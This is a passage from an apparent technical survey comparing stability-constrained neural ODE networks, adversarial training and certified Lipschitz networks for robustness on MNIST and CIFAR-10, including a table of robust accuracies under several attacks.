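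Limiting only the ODE block also leaves the other layers able to amplify perturbations. De Marinis and colleagues fix the spectral norm of the last layer at 1 but keep the earlier layers' norms at their values from ordinary training. Their bound on the MNIST network's Lipschitz constant is $e^{\delta}\|A_1\|$, where $A_1$ is the first layer's matrix, so a small $\delta$ guarantees little robustness if $\|A_1\|$ is large.

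### Compared with adversarial training and certified networks

Certified Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by limiting every layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Stable dynamics can provide such layers. For example, the step $x - hA^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$ with $h \le 2/\|A\|^2$ never increases the distance between two inputs. If all the other layers meet the same limit, an image classified with margin $m$ provably keeps its predicted class under any perturbation smaller than $m/\sqrt2$.

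The table compares the approaches on CIFAR-10. The comparison assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1 throughout.

| Network | Budget | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, stabilised throughout | $\ell_\infty$, 0.031 | 89.36% | at most 11.20% | Carlini–Wagner attack |
| SODEF on an adversarially trained network | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | – | at most 52.2% | transferred Auto-PGD |
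| Leading adversarially trained network, April 2026 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.68% | at most 73.71% | leaderboard evaluation |
| Rahnama and colleagues, limits only | $\ell_2$, 0.4 | – | at most 50.4% | 100-step PGD |
| Adversarially trained networks, mean of 20 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 91.79% | at most 76.36% | leaderboard evaluation |
| AOL Large, certified Lipschitz network | $\ell_2$, 0.42 | 71.6% | at least 49.0% | proof |

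Network size and training data differ between the rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of each method. AlexNet, for example, is far smaller than the leading networks. Still, no network here that relies on stability alone comes close to the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under a strong attack. The coupled-oscillator network from the second section is a possible exception, but its random starting states make its reported robust accuracy harder to confirm.

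AOL Large has a proven accuracy of 49.0%, which no attack within the perturbation budget can lower. The Lyapunov-limited AlexNet had 50.4% accuracy under PGD at a slightly smaller budget, but a better attack could lower that figure. The LipNeXt networks of 2026 improve on AOL Large at smaller budgets, but certified networks still classify far fewer unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly than the best adversarially trained networks.
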